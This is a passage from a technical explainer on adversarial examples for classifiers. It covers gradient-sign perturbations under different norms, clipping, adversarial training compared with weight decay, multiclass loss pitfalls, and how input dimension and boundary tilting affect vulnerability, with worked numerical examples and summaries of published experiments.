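There are eight ways to move every feature up or down by exactly 0.1. They give scores of −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.65, and only the first is negative and flips the label. An adversary who chooses the wrong direction for only the third feature, which has the smallest weight, gets a score of 0.05 and fails to flip the label. If each feature instead moves by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the label flips only about once in 384 tries.

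The step depends only on the signs of the weights. The third feature moves as far as the first, although its weight is only a quarter as large, because moving it that far does not increase the l-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change.

### Other norms

Under the l2 and l1 norms, the features share a budget, and the adversary has to spend it where it lowers the score most. Hölder's inequality caps the drop in score at ε‖w‖_q. For any finite p above 1, the perturbation that reaches this cap is

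δ_i = −ε sign(w_i) (|w_i| / ‖w‖_q)^(q−1).

For l2, q is 2 and the formula becomes −εw/‖w‖_2, so each feature moves in proportion to its weight. As p grows, the exponent q − 1 approaches 0 and every feature with a nonzero weight moves by nearly ε, approaching the gradient-sign step. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the change concentrates on the feature with the largest absolute weight. At p = 1, the adversary puts the whole change on that feature, or splits it in any proportion among several features if they tie.

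With ε = 0.1, the three-feature example gives these results:

| Norm | Worst perturbation | Drop in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.350 | −0.050 |
| l2 | (−0.087, 0.044, −0.022) | 0.229 | 0.071 |
| l1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.200 | 0.100 |

Only the l-infinity perturbation flips the label, but it is also larger than the other two when measured in their own norms. Its l2 norm is 0.173, and a perturbation with that l2 norm, in the direction that lowers the score most, would lower it by 0.397.

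A budget can also allow larger changes in some directions than in others. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies paraphrases that flip the output of a financial sentiment classifier. The adversary must keep the paraphrase close in meaning to the original, as measured by a second language model. Because text is discrete, the paper approximates the paraphrases near a given sentence by a continuous change u, whose size is √(uᵀBu). The matrix B records how strongly a change in each direction affects the second model's representation. If v is the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to u, the score can change by at most √(vᵀB⁻¹v) per unit of budget. In this approximation, the label can flip once the budget exceeds the score margin divided by that quantity. This is the input-margin formula with a dual norm that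 depends on the sentence.

### The same step from the loss

Attack programs usually work with the gradient of the loss, which training software already computes. For logistic regression, which passes a linear score through the sigmoid function σ, the two gradients lead to the same step. Write y = +1 or −1 for the true label. The product y f(x) is then a *signed score*, positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and the loss is

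L = log(1 + e^(−y f(x))).

Its gradient with respect to the input is −y σ(−y f(x)) w. The factor σ(−y f(x)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. It is always positive, so it has no effect on the signs, and

ε sign(gradient of L) = −εy sign(w).

This is the step derived above when y = +1 and its reverse when y = −1. In the three-feature example with true label +1, the loss gradient is (−0.851, 0.426, −0.213), and its signs again give the step (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1).

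The method finds the worst perturbation exactly here. The loss depends on the input only through the signed score and always rises when that score falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. The gradient underestimates the size of the rise, however, because the loss curve bends upwards. It gives a rise of 0.149, while the loss actually rises by 0.164, from 0.554 to 0.718.

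If the classifier already mislabels an input, the step moves the score further to the wrong side of the boundary. In the example, an input with true label +1 and a score of −0.3 moves to −0.65, so its predicted label stays −1. An adversary who wants to flip the predicted label should use that label for y instead of the true one.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the step on a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The error rate was 1.6 percent on the original images and 99 percent after a step with ε = 0.25. That step is a quarter of the brightness range, far more than a rounding error, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits easily. Because the step is exact for this model, no other perturbation within the same l-infinity limit could have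 caused more errors.

The gradient of a linear score is the same for every input, so the adversary needs only one pattern, which is added to images of one digit and subtracted from images of the other. The pattern consists of the signs of the weights that the model uses to tell a 3 from a 7, but a person looking at it would not readily connect it with the difference between those digits.

### Clipping to valid pixel values

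The altered input (0.9, 1.1, 0.9) is not a valid image if brightness must lie between 0 and 1. An attack program can *clip* it by replacing values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0. The second pixel then stays at 1, and the score becomes 1.8 − 1 + 0.45 − 1.2 = 0.05. The label stays the same because the pixel limits raise the l-infinity margin to 0.12.

Under an l-infinity limit, the clipped step is still the worst valid change. Each pixel can vary independently from the higher of x_i − ε and 0 to the lower of x_i + ε and 1, and clipping leaves it at the end of that range that lowers the score most. The score drops by the sum of each pixel's absolute weight times the distance it moves. On images like MNIST's, where most pixels start at or near one end of the scale, clipping can cancel a large part of the step. Goodfellow and colleagues state that no change within the limit is worse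 than the unclipped step, but their guarantee considers only the l-infinity limit and not the range of valid pixel values.

With an l2 limit, clipping can leave part of the allowed norm unused. At ε = 0.15, the best unclipped perturbation in the example is (−0.131, 0.065, −0.033). Clipping removes the change to the second pixel and leaves a score of 0.022. If the adversary instead makes larger changes to the other two pixels, the perturbation (−0.146, 0, −0.036) has the same l2 norm of 0.15, keeps every pixel in range and lowers the score to −0.009, which flips the label. Under an l1 limit, the adversary should start with the pixel that has the largest absolute weight among those that can still move in the useful direction, and go on to the next largest once that pixel reaches the end of its range.

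Projected gradient descent is a general remedy. After each step, it moves back to the nearest point that satisfies both the norm limit and the pixel limits. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) include this correction in their attack in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. For a linear score, this procedure converges to the worst valid perturbation.

### Training against the worst case

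Adversarial training normally requires running an attack on each training example. Logistic regression doesn't need this, because the worst perturbation under an l-infinity limit always lowers the signed score by ε‖w‖_1. The worst-case loss on an example is therefore

log(1 + e^(−(y f(x) − ε‖w‖_1))),

and the training program can minimise its average over the data directly. Goodfellow and colleagues derive this version of logistic regression, though their printed formula multiplies the penalty by y as well. For examples with label −1, that would turn the penalty into a bonus for large weights.

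For a correctly classified example, y f(x) − ε‖w‖_1 equals ‖w‖_1 times the difference between the input margin and ε. This is positive exactly when the input margin is larger than ε, so the loss becomes small only for examples whose margin exceeds ε. If limits on pixel values block part of the step, the formula overstates the drop in the score. For other norms, the penalty is ε‖w‖_q. Training against l1 perturbations therefore penalises only the largest absolute weight, which favours spreading the weight over many features. Training against l-infinity perturbations instead favours concentrating the weight on the few features that separate the classes best.

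The l1 norm of the weights also appears in *l1 weight decay*, a standard way to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. Weight decay adds λ‖w‖_1 to the average loss, where λ is a constant the designer picks. Adversarial training instead puts its penalty inside the logarithm, so the penalty behaves differently once the model does well.

Weight decay increases the training objective by λ for each extra unit of l1 norm. Under adversarial training, with the signed scores held fixed, the increase per unit is ε times the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label after the worst perturbation. In the three-feature example with ε = 0.1, the signed score after the perturbation is −0.05, so the wrong label has a probability of 0.512 and the increase is 0.051 per unit. If the signed score after the perturbation were 5, the increase would be only 0.0007 per unit. The adversarial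 penalty therefore shrinks as correct predictions become more confident, while weight decay with λ = 0.1 would still add 0.1 per unit.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe l1 weight decay as more "worst case" than adversarial training for this reason. This is true when λ equals ε, because lowering the signed score by some amount never raises the logistic loss by more than that amount. The adversarial loss is therefore at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖_1. In the example, the adversarial loss is 0.718, and the ordinary loss with weight decay is 0.554 + 0.35 = 0.904. A smaller λ can make weight decay the milder of the two.

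The two penalties also respond differently when all the weights and the constant grow by the same factor, which moves no boundary. Multiplying them by 10 in the example has these effects:

| Quantity | Original weights | Weights times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| l1 norm of the weights | 3.5 | 35 |
| Adversarial loss, ε = 0.05 | 0.633 | 0.252 |
| Adversarial loss, ε = 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.974 |

The input's l-infinity margin is 0.086 in both columns. Scaling up the weights reduces the adversarial loss when ε is below the margin and increases it when ε is above. If some linear classifier gives every training example an input margin above ε, adversarial training can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling that classifier up. Weight decay eventually stops this growth, however large the margins are.

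The penalty may not fade. Some datasets allow no linear classifier with such margins, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training makes a model that already fits its training data poorly fit it even worse. They also compared the two methods on a neural network for MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but l1 weight decay on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025.

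### Three or more classes

With several classes, the usual loss is the *cross-entropy*, minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the true class t. In terms of the scores, it is

L = log(1 + the sum over k ≠ t of e^(z_k(x) − z_t(x))).

With two classes, the loss depends on a single score difference, so the gradient-sign step remains exact for linear scores. With three or more, the loss combines several differences, and the perturbation that raises it most may not push any other class's score above the true class's, even when a different perturbation would.

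Here is a classifier with two features and three linear scores, from an appendix to the paper by Robey and colleagues:

z_1 = −x_2
z_2 = −x_1
z_3 = x_1

At x = (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the true class is 1. Their softmax probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The gradient of the cross-entropy adds up, for each competitor k, its probability times the weight difference w_k − w_1. These differences are (−1, 1) for class 2 and (1, 1) for class 3, so the gradient is

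0.212 × (−1, 1) + 0.212 × (1, 1) = (0, 0.424).

The score for class 2 increases when x_1 falls and the score for class 3 increases when x_1 rises. These effects cancel, so the gradient-sign step moves only x_2. The new input is (0, −1 + ε), with scores of 1 − ε, 0 and 0, so the label changes only when ε exceeds 1.

An adversary does better by following the gradient of the score difference z_2 − z_1 = x_2 − x_1, which is (−1, 1). The step leads to (−ε, −1 + ε), where the scores are 1 − ε, ε and −ε. Class 2 overtakes class 1 once ε exceeds 0.5. This threshold is the true l-infinity margin, equal to the score gap of 1 divided by the l1 norm of the weight difference, which is 2. A single step on the cross-entropy therefore overestimates the input's robustness by a factor of two.

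In l-infinity, this failure requires an exact tie. If x_1 is 0.01 instead of 0, class 3 is slightly more probable than class 2 and the first entry of the gradient is slightly positive. The sign function turns that entry into a full step of ε, and the label flips to class 3 at an ε just above 0.495. Maximising the cross-entropy over all permitted perturbations would also avoid the failure, even at the tie, because the loss is highest where x_1 moves by the full ε in either direction.

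The l2 version is more robust to such adjustments. Robey (2024) works through it in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* with an l2 limit of 0.8. The perturbation that maximises the cross-entropy over the whole permitted disc is (0, 0.8), which gives scores of 0.2, 0 and 0, so the label is still correct. The step of the same length that maximises the class 3 score minus the class 1 score is (0.566, 0.566), which gives scores of 0.434, −0.566 and 0.566 and causes an error. The true l2 margin is 1/√2, about 0.707. The cross-entropy attack still fails at this limit when x_1 is changed to 0.01, because its best perturbation turns only slightly towards class 3 and falls well short of the boundary.

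Robey and colleagues trace the problem to using the same loss to train the classifier and to choose the perturbation. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Lowering the bound in training therefore limits the error, but an adversary who raises it need not cause an error. Suppose a perturbation in a ten-class problem gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one competitor 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The predicted label is correct and the loss is 2.21. A different perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and one competitor 0.51, so the label is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An adversary who maximises the loss will choose the first perturbation, which leaves the label correct.

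The same thing can happen with linear scores under an l-infinity limit, without any tie. Suppose the true class still scores −x_2 and class 2 still scores −x_1, but ten classes that each score x_1 − 2 replace class 3. At (0, −1), the true class scores 1, class 2 scores 0, and the other ten score −2. Class 2 is the nearest competitor, with an l-infinity margin of 0.5. But each of the ten has e^(−2) = 0.135 times class 2's probability, so their combined probability is 1.35 times class 2's. The gradient-sign step therefore raises x_1, which lowers class 2's score, and the label doesn't flip until ε exceeds 1.5.

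At ε = 0.6, the perturbation that raises x_1 gives a cross-entropy of 1.11 and leaves the label correct, while the one that lowers x_1 gives 1.00 and causes an error. The loss is highest at a corner of the permitted box where the label is still correct, so more computation spent maximizing the loss won't find the error.

The attack becomes exact again when it targets score differences. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, does this from the start, maximising one class's score minus the largest of the others while limiting the perturbation's size in any chosen norm. Robey and colleagues maximise z_k − z_t separately for each wrong class k and keep the perturbation with the largest result. They prove that this perturbation causes an error if the result is positive, and that no permitted perturbation does if it is negative. The proof holds for any scores, linear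 or not, provided that the adversary finds each maximum.

For linear scores, the worst perturbation against competitor k is ε sign(w_k − w_t), so checking every competitor among K classes takes K − 1 gradient-sign steps. The step for the competitor with the smallest ratio in the many-class margin formula flips the label at the smallest ε. The sign of the cross-entropy gradient often gives the same step. For example, at the input (1, 1) in the classifier with classes A, B and C, the loss gradient is (−0.67, 0.69), which has the same signs as the weight difference (−4, 3) for the nearest class, C. The step therefore flips the label as soon as ε exceeds 1/7, the exact l-infinity margin.

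Competing directions also complicate adversarial training. Usually no single perturbation does the most damage against every competing class at once, so the worst-case cross-entropy has no formula as simple as the two-class one. Adding ε‖w_k − w_t‖_1 to each score difference separately gives only an upper bound. In the three-class example with ε = 0.6, the bound is 1.24 and the true worst case is 0.95, because lowering x_1 favors class 2 and raising it favors class 3. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same criticism of l1 weight decay with several classes, which treats each output as if the adversary could perturb it independently.

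For a nonlinear classifier, a gradient again replaces w_k − w_t, and the resulting step is the worst change only for a linear approximation of the classifier. How close the step comes to the worst change for the classifier itself depends on how accurate the approximation is within a distance ε of the input.

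## Why many tiny changes add up: the number of input features

With three features, randomly choosing whether to raise or lower each one matches the gradient-sign step one time in eight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has three brightness values per pixel, so it has 150,528 features. With that many features, random changes practically never match the gradient-sign step, and their effect on a linear score can be hundreds of times smaller.

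### Worst-case and random changes of the same size

The gradient-sign step moves every feature by exactly ε and changes a linear score by ε‖w‖_1. If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each feature's move, the contributions to the score average zero and partly cancel. These contributions are independent, so their variances add. The total change has variance ε²(w_1² + ... + w_d²), and its typical size (the standard deviation) is ε‖w‖_2.

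Both perturbations have an l-infinity norm of ε and an l2 norm of ε√d, so they differ only in direction. The first moves the score ‖w‖_1 / ‖w‖_2 times as far as the second typically does. This ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and √d if all the weights have the same size. For the weights (2, −1, 0.5), the ratio is 1.53.

For the photograph, suppose every weight is either 1/√d or −1/√d, about 0.0026 in size. Suppose also that the features are standardised, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and uncorrelated with each other. The score then has a standard deviation of 1. With ε = 0.004, the two perturbations have these effects:

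- The worst-case perturbation moves the score by 0.004 × 388 = 1.55.
- The random perturbation typically moves it by 0.004 × 1 = 0.004.

Each feature contributes only about 0.00001 to the worst-case change in the score, but all 150,528 contributions have the same sign, so they add up to about 1.55. If the scores follow a bell curve, 88 percent of inputs score between -1.55 and 1.55, so this change can flip their labels. If the signs of the feature changes are random instead, about half of them, typically give or take 194, match the worst case, and the contributions nearly cancel. The chance that random changes move the score by 1 or more is below one in 10^13,000.

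A person could not see either change. If a pixel's standard deviation is a quarter of the brightness range, a change of 0.004 standard deviations is about a quarter of one level on the 0 to 255 scale, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Changing every feature by one full level could move the score by up to about 6.

### From d to √d

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this argument. If the d weights have an average absolute value of m and each feature can change by at most ε, the worst-case change in the score is εmd. Since ε does not depend on d, this change grows in proportion to d when m is fixed. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography", because a signal too faint to notice can outweigh much stronger ones if it aligns with the weights.

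But weights usually shrink as the number of inputs, d, grows, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019). Engineers normally start training from random weights with a variance inversely proportional to d, which keeps the scores about the same size for any d. The average absolute weight is then proportional to 1/√d, and the worst-case change in the score is proportional to ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

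The next table compares the two assumptions for ε = 0.004, starting from the same weights at 32 pixels a side.

| Pixels a side | Features d | Worst-case change, weights fixed at 0.018 | Worst-case change, weights of 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 224 | 150,528 | 10.9 | 1.55 |

The changes in the third column are larger partly because the typical score also grows when the weights are fixed. At 224 pixels a side, the typical score is 7, and the worst-case change of 10.9 is 1.55 times that. Relative to the typical score, the worst-case change therefore grows with √d under either assumption, as long as the features are uncorrelated.

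To stop this growth, the weights would have to shrink in proportion to 1/d. Starting from smaller weights doesn't work in a deep network, because the signal fades from layer to layer until training becomes impossible.

The √d result also holds for other norms if the limit grows with image size. Changing every pixel by a fixed amount gives a perturbation whose l2 norm is proportional to √d, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the l2 limit grow at that rate. With a fixed l2 limit, the worst-case change would not grow with d, because the l2 norm of these weights is 1 for any d.

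### The theorem for untrained networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d result for networks with any number of layers, both fully connected and convolutional. (A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image.) The networks use the *ReLU* operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof makes five assumptions:

- Every weight is random with mean zero, and its variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron.
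- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- Every input feature has the same pattern of connections to the output.

A standard way of setting the initial weights satisfies the first two assumptions by design, and the third is usually a good approximation. Convolutional networks satisfy the last assumption except near the edges of the image.

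The proof writes a score's sensitivity to one pixel as a sum over all paths through the network from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU blocks it. In the average of the squared sensitivity, the cross terms between different paths average to zero because the weights are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Only the square of each path's contribution remains, with a factor of 2/n × 1/2 = 1/n for every neuron on the path that has n inputs.

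The product of these factors is also the probability that a random walk takes a particular path. The walk starts at the score and moves back towards the image, choosing one of the n inputs with equal chance at each neuron. It must end at some input feature, so the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. The squared l2 norm of the gradient therefore averages 1, whatever the network's depth, width or input size. By the last assumption, each feature gets an equal share, 1/d. The size of its sensitivity is then about 1/√d, and the l1 norm of the gradient grows with √d.

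The theorem does not cover residual networks, which have shortcut connections that skip layers. Average pooling, which replaces a block of n values with their mean, weakens the effect because its weights are 1/n instead of roughly 1/√n. In theory, if a network shrinks the image only by average pooling, the l1 norm of its gradient doesn't depend on d. On CIFAR-10, trained networks with average pooling resisted attacks better than others of nearly equal accuracy, though by less than the theory predicts.

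Training breaks the assumptions about the network's weights, so experiments are needed to determine whether the √d growth persists in trained networks.

### Enlarging the same images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network for each image size and each strength of adversarial training. All the networks had the same number of parameters, and those for larger images had filters spread out to cover similar parts of the picture. The attack used projected gradient descent and could change each pixel's value by at most 0.08 percent of its range, a fifth of one brightness level.

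After ordinary training, the l1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew with √d, where d is the number of input features, and the networks became more vulnerable. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies d by 64 and √d by 8. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it. Accuracy barely changed at first, but it had begun to fall by the time the growth had nearly stopped.

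Vulnerability need not grow when images are enlarged by copying pixels, because copying adds no information. At 256 pixels a side, each original pixel has 64 copies. A linear classifier could give each copy 1/64 of the original weight, which would leave its scores, the l1 norm of its weights and its l-infinity margins unchanged. Vulnerability grows if the weights on the copies differ and partly cancel. Those differences have no effect on an enlarged image, where all 64 copies are equal, but an adversary can change each copy separately.

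On training images, the l1 norm of the gradients fell during training and became independent of image size, even without adversarial training. On test images, it rose during training and still grew in proportion to √d with image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, a network tends to return to the steep gradients it started with. The √d growth therefore depends on where in the input space the gradients are measured, which the theorem about random weights could not have shown.

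A second experiment used real photographs with 256 pixels a side and shrunken copies of them, so the larger versions contained real extra detail. Classifiers were again more vulnerable on larger images. But adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so shrinking every image would be a poor defence.

### Why random noise misses the problem

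The first experiments on the subject showed that chosen changes lower accuracy far more than random ones. Szegedy and colleagues altered MNIST digits with perturbations chosen for a particular network. These had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 and reduced the network's accuracy to 0 percent. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, five times as large, caused only 4.3 percent errors in one network with two hidden layers. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range from blank to ink, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 percent.

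Linear arithmetic explains much of this. An MNIST image has 784 features, so a random change must be about √784 = 28 times as large as the worst l2 perturbation to have the same typical effect on a linear score. Noise of standard deviation 1 is only about 17 times as large as the chosen perturbations. This noise would flip about 5 percent of labels for a two-class linear score with a margin of average size. The actual error rate is much higher, at 49 percent, probably because some digits have margins far below the average and each digit can be mistaken for any of nine others.

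Training on noisy images doesn't help much, because random noise usually barely changes the score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with every pixel randomly moved up or down by the full ε. It still mislabelled 86.2 percent of gradient-sign examples, compared with 89.4 percent for a network trained without noise. Adversarial training lowered the rate to 17.9 percent.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how rarely random testing finds a nearby boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at an l2 distance r from the input, and a tester draws a random perturbation from a ball of radius R around the input. The probability of crossing the boundary is at most

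½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

If R is ten times r, this bound is 0.49 for three features, about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image, and below one in 10^300 for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

They also tested trained networks. For each image that an attack could flip, they tried 2,000 random perturbations with l2 norms up to ten times that of the smallest successful attack. On ImageNet, attacks succeeded on 94.2 percent of the images given to a standard 50-layer network, but the random perturbations flipped only 2.5 percent of those images. Someone who tested this network only with random noise would have judged it very stable.

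The flat-boundary formula underestimates how often noise flips a label. For CIFAR-10, it predicts a flip within 2,000 tries per image for at most one image in 5,000. Sutton and colleagues found a flip for about 41 percent of the vulnerable test images, using networks that each distinguished two classes. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the attacks missed smaller perturbations and so overestimated r.

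The bound also assumes that the l2 norm of the noise stays fixed as d grows. If each feature instead receives noise of a fixed size, the l2 norm grows with √d, and the chance of flipping a linear score need not shrink. The same paper describes a case in which typical inputs lie closer to the boundary as d grows, so random noise keeps causing errors. Random testing misses a boundary that is close enough for an adversary to cross but not close enough for an arbitrary change to cross.

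### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument from dimension because extra features add terms to the score itself as well as to the change an adversary can make in it. If both grow at the same rate, the input margin stays the same.

They state that this happens whenever the distributions of weights and pixel values do not change with d. That condition is not quite sufficient, because the score of an image with uncorrelated features grows only as √d. The features must also tend to have the same sign as their weights. If each feature is shifted on average by s in the direction that raises the score, the score is s‖w‖_1, the worst perturbation changes it by ε‖w‖_1, and the l-infinity margin is s for any number of features. Real images can fit this pattern because neighbouring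 pixels tend to carry the same information.

Their test used a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to keep its boundary far from the examples, to tell 3s from 7s. They enlarged the MNIST images from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation, which multiplied the number of features by 51, and added slight noise to both versions. The classifiers for both sizes had an error rate of 2.7 percent. Getting 99 percent of the digits misclassified required a perturbation with an l2 norm of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger. Per pixel, that is 0.16 and 0.155, so the larger images were hardly more vulnerable. If vulnerability had grown with √d, an l2 norm of 4.6 would have been enough at both sizes.

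Tanay and Griffin also built a problem with 10,000 features and no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half, so the smallest l-infinity change that reaches the boundary turns the whole right half grey. A person would also see that image as halfway between the classes. So a linear score with many features is not enough to make a classifier fragile.

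Tanay and Griffin explain these label flips by what they call *boundary tilting*. Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and they vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the images well but tilt so that it passes close to all of them in a direction in which they barely vary.

Suppose an input has two features, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 0.000001, and only the first determines the correct label. If the boundary is perpendicular to the first feature's axis, an input whose first feature is 1 has an l2 margin of about 1. Tilting the boundary puts more of the weight on the second feature. When the angle between the weight vector and the first axis increases from 9 to 81 degrees, only 0.2 percent of inputs change their label, but the typical margin shrinks from 0.99 to 0.16. If the second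 feature did not vary at all, no label would change at any angle below 90 degrees, but the margins could become arbitrarily small. We can learn almost nothing about this tilt from accuracy on ordinary images.

Tanay and Griffin showed that tilting occurs in practice when a classifier fits its training data too closely. They replaced 5 percent of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise. With *regularisation*, here a penalty on large weights, the classifier tilted by about 3 degrees from the direction joining the average images of the two classes. Without regularisation, it fitted every noisy training image and tilted by 87 degrees, and barely visible perturbations could fool it. Both classifiers had 10,000 input features.

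On the MNIST digits, the tilt likewise rose from 4 to 83 degrees as the regularisation weakened. With strong regularisation, the perturbations were easy to see and resembled an average 3 minus an average 7, but with weak regularisation they were faint and noise-like, much like those that fool deep networks on photographs.

One variant was far more fragile. It was trained on data rescaled so that every direction had equal variance, including directions in which the digits barely differed. It misclassified only 1.5 percent of test digits, yet perturbations with an l2 norm of around 10^−18 could change its labels. Random noise could too, as expected when inputs lie almost on the boundary.

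These experiments show that the number of features alone does not determine a linear classifier's vulnerability. The extension to deep networks was only a hypothesis, based on how similar the perturbations look. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the decision boundary's tilt.

### Larger images and unused directions

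The two enlargement experiments seem to conflict, since vulnerability grew in the convolutional networks but not in the support vector machine. A likely reason is that the classifiers weight the added pixels differently. The support vector machine penalises the l2 norm of its weights, which favours spreading them evenly over near-identical pixels, so the added pixels give an adversary no extra advantage. A network starts with different random weights on each copy, and ordinary training does little to even them out. The differences between copied pixels are an extreme case of directions in which the data do not vary. On this reading, adding pixels gives the boundary more directions in which it can tilt, and training determines how much it tilts in them.

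Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved a similar result for trained two-layer networks. It concerns the gap between the number of input features and the *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. As this gap widens, the l-infinity change needed to flip a label shrinks towards zero, while the l2 change levels off. The theorem assumes that the data form well-separated clusters, each with its own small random offset in the otherwise unused directions. A network can learn to rely on these offsets, and an adversary can then imitate them. If the offsets are as large as the theorem allows, the l-infinity change falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the gap, much like the √d result for untrained networks.

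To test the idea, Haldar and colleagues put a grey border around MNIST digits. The border was identical in every image, so it carried no information, but networks became easier to fool as it widened. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs of 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The number of features rose 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. The networks were about 99 percent accurate, but those trained on larger photographs were more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks.

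In the largest comparison so far, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images, at four sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The change per pixel needed to fool 90 percent of the correctly labelled images generally fell as the images grew, even for adversarially trained networks. In one of these, a 50-layer network for seeds, the root-mean-square change fell from 0.016 to 0.0066, a factor of 2.4. A fall in proportion to 1/√d would have been a factor of 6.25. In another adversarially trained network the change fell by a factor of 5.5, so the rate varies a good deal with the network's design.

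This looks less encouraging than the enlargement experiment, where strong adversarial training removed the dependence on size. But the training differed, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as the label flipped. Their networks were therefore trained mainly on images just past the boundary.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested a rival explanation based on high-dimensional geometry. In that theory, if the images of each class are spread widely enough through the space of pixel values, almost every image must lie near a boundary, whatever the classifier. They found instead that each class occupied a tiny share of the space, and that the share shrank at least exponentially as the number of features grew. With the measured values, the theory's lower limit on the proportion of vulnerable images is below zero, so it doesn't show that any images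 must be vulnerable. The researchers leave open whether the growing vulnerability comes from the distribution of real images or from the design of the networks.

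## How well one gradient step works on neural networks

If a neural network's gradient changes enough on the way to the boundary, a step of the length the linear formula predicts can fall short of it, or the score can start rising again before it reaches zero.

### How much curvature a step can tolerate

Suppose a two-class score is smooth and has a positive value f at the input, where its gradient has l2 norm g. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most H per unit of l2 distance. H bounds the score's *curvature*, and is 0 for a linear score. Along a perturbation of length r, the gradient's difference from its value at the input grows from 0 to at most Hr, and averages at most Hr/2. The final score is therefore within Hr²/2 of the linear prediction made from the score and gradient at the input.

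A step of length r directly against the gradient has a predicted drop of gr, so the score afterwards is at most

f − gr + Hr²/2.

This expression is smallest at r = g/H, where it equals f − g²/(2H). Some step along the gradient is therefore certain to flip the label if

g² > 2Hf.

The expression first reaches zero at the smaller root of the quadratic, so the input margin is at most

(g − √(g² − 2Hf)) / H.

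For a lower limit, suppose that all the curvature helps the adversary. No perturbation of length r can bring the score below f − gr − Hr²/2, so the input margin is at least

(√(g² + 2Hf) − g) / H.

With f = 0.3 and g = 2.3, the linear formula f/g gives an l2 margin of 0.130. The table shows how far the true margin can be from this estimate.

| Curvature bound H | Margin is at least | Margin is at most |
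|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.157 |
| 20 | 0.093 | no guarantee |

At H = 20, g² is 5.29 and 2Hf is 12, so the flip is no longer guaranteed. The score might fall to 0.168 at a distance of 0.115 and then rise again, and if it curves upwards like this in every direction, no perturbation flips the label. If it curves downwards instead, the boundary is only 0.093 away, closer than the linear formula predicts. The flip is guaranteed for H up to about 8.8, and within that range the true margin is between 0.83 and 2 times the linear estimate.

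The gradient-sign step has a predicted drop of ε times the gradient's l1 norm. Its l2 norm is ε√d, so curvature can reduce that drop by up to Hε²d/2. Some ε is certain to flip the label if the square of the gradient's l1 norm exceeds 2Hdf. This condition is stricter than the one for a step along the gradient itself, unless all the gradient's entries have the same size.

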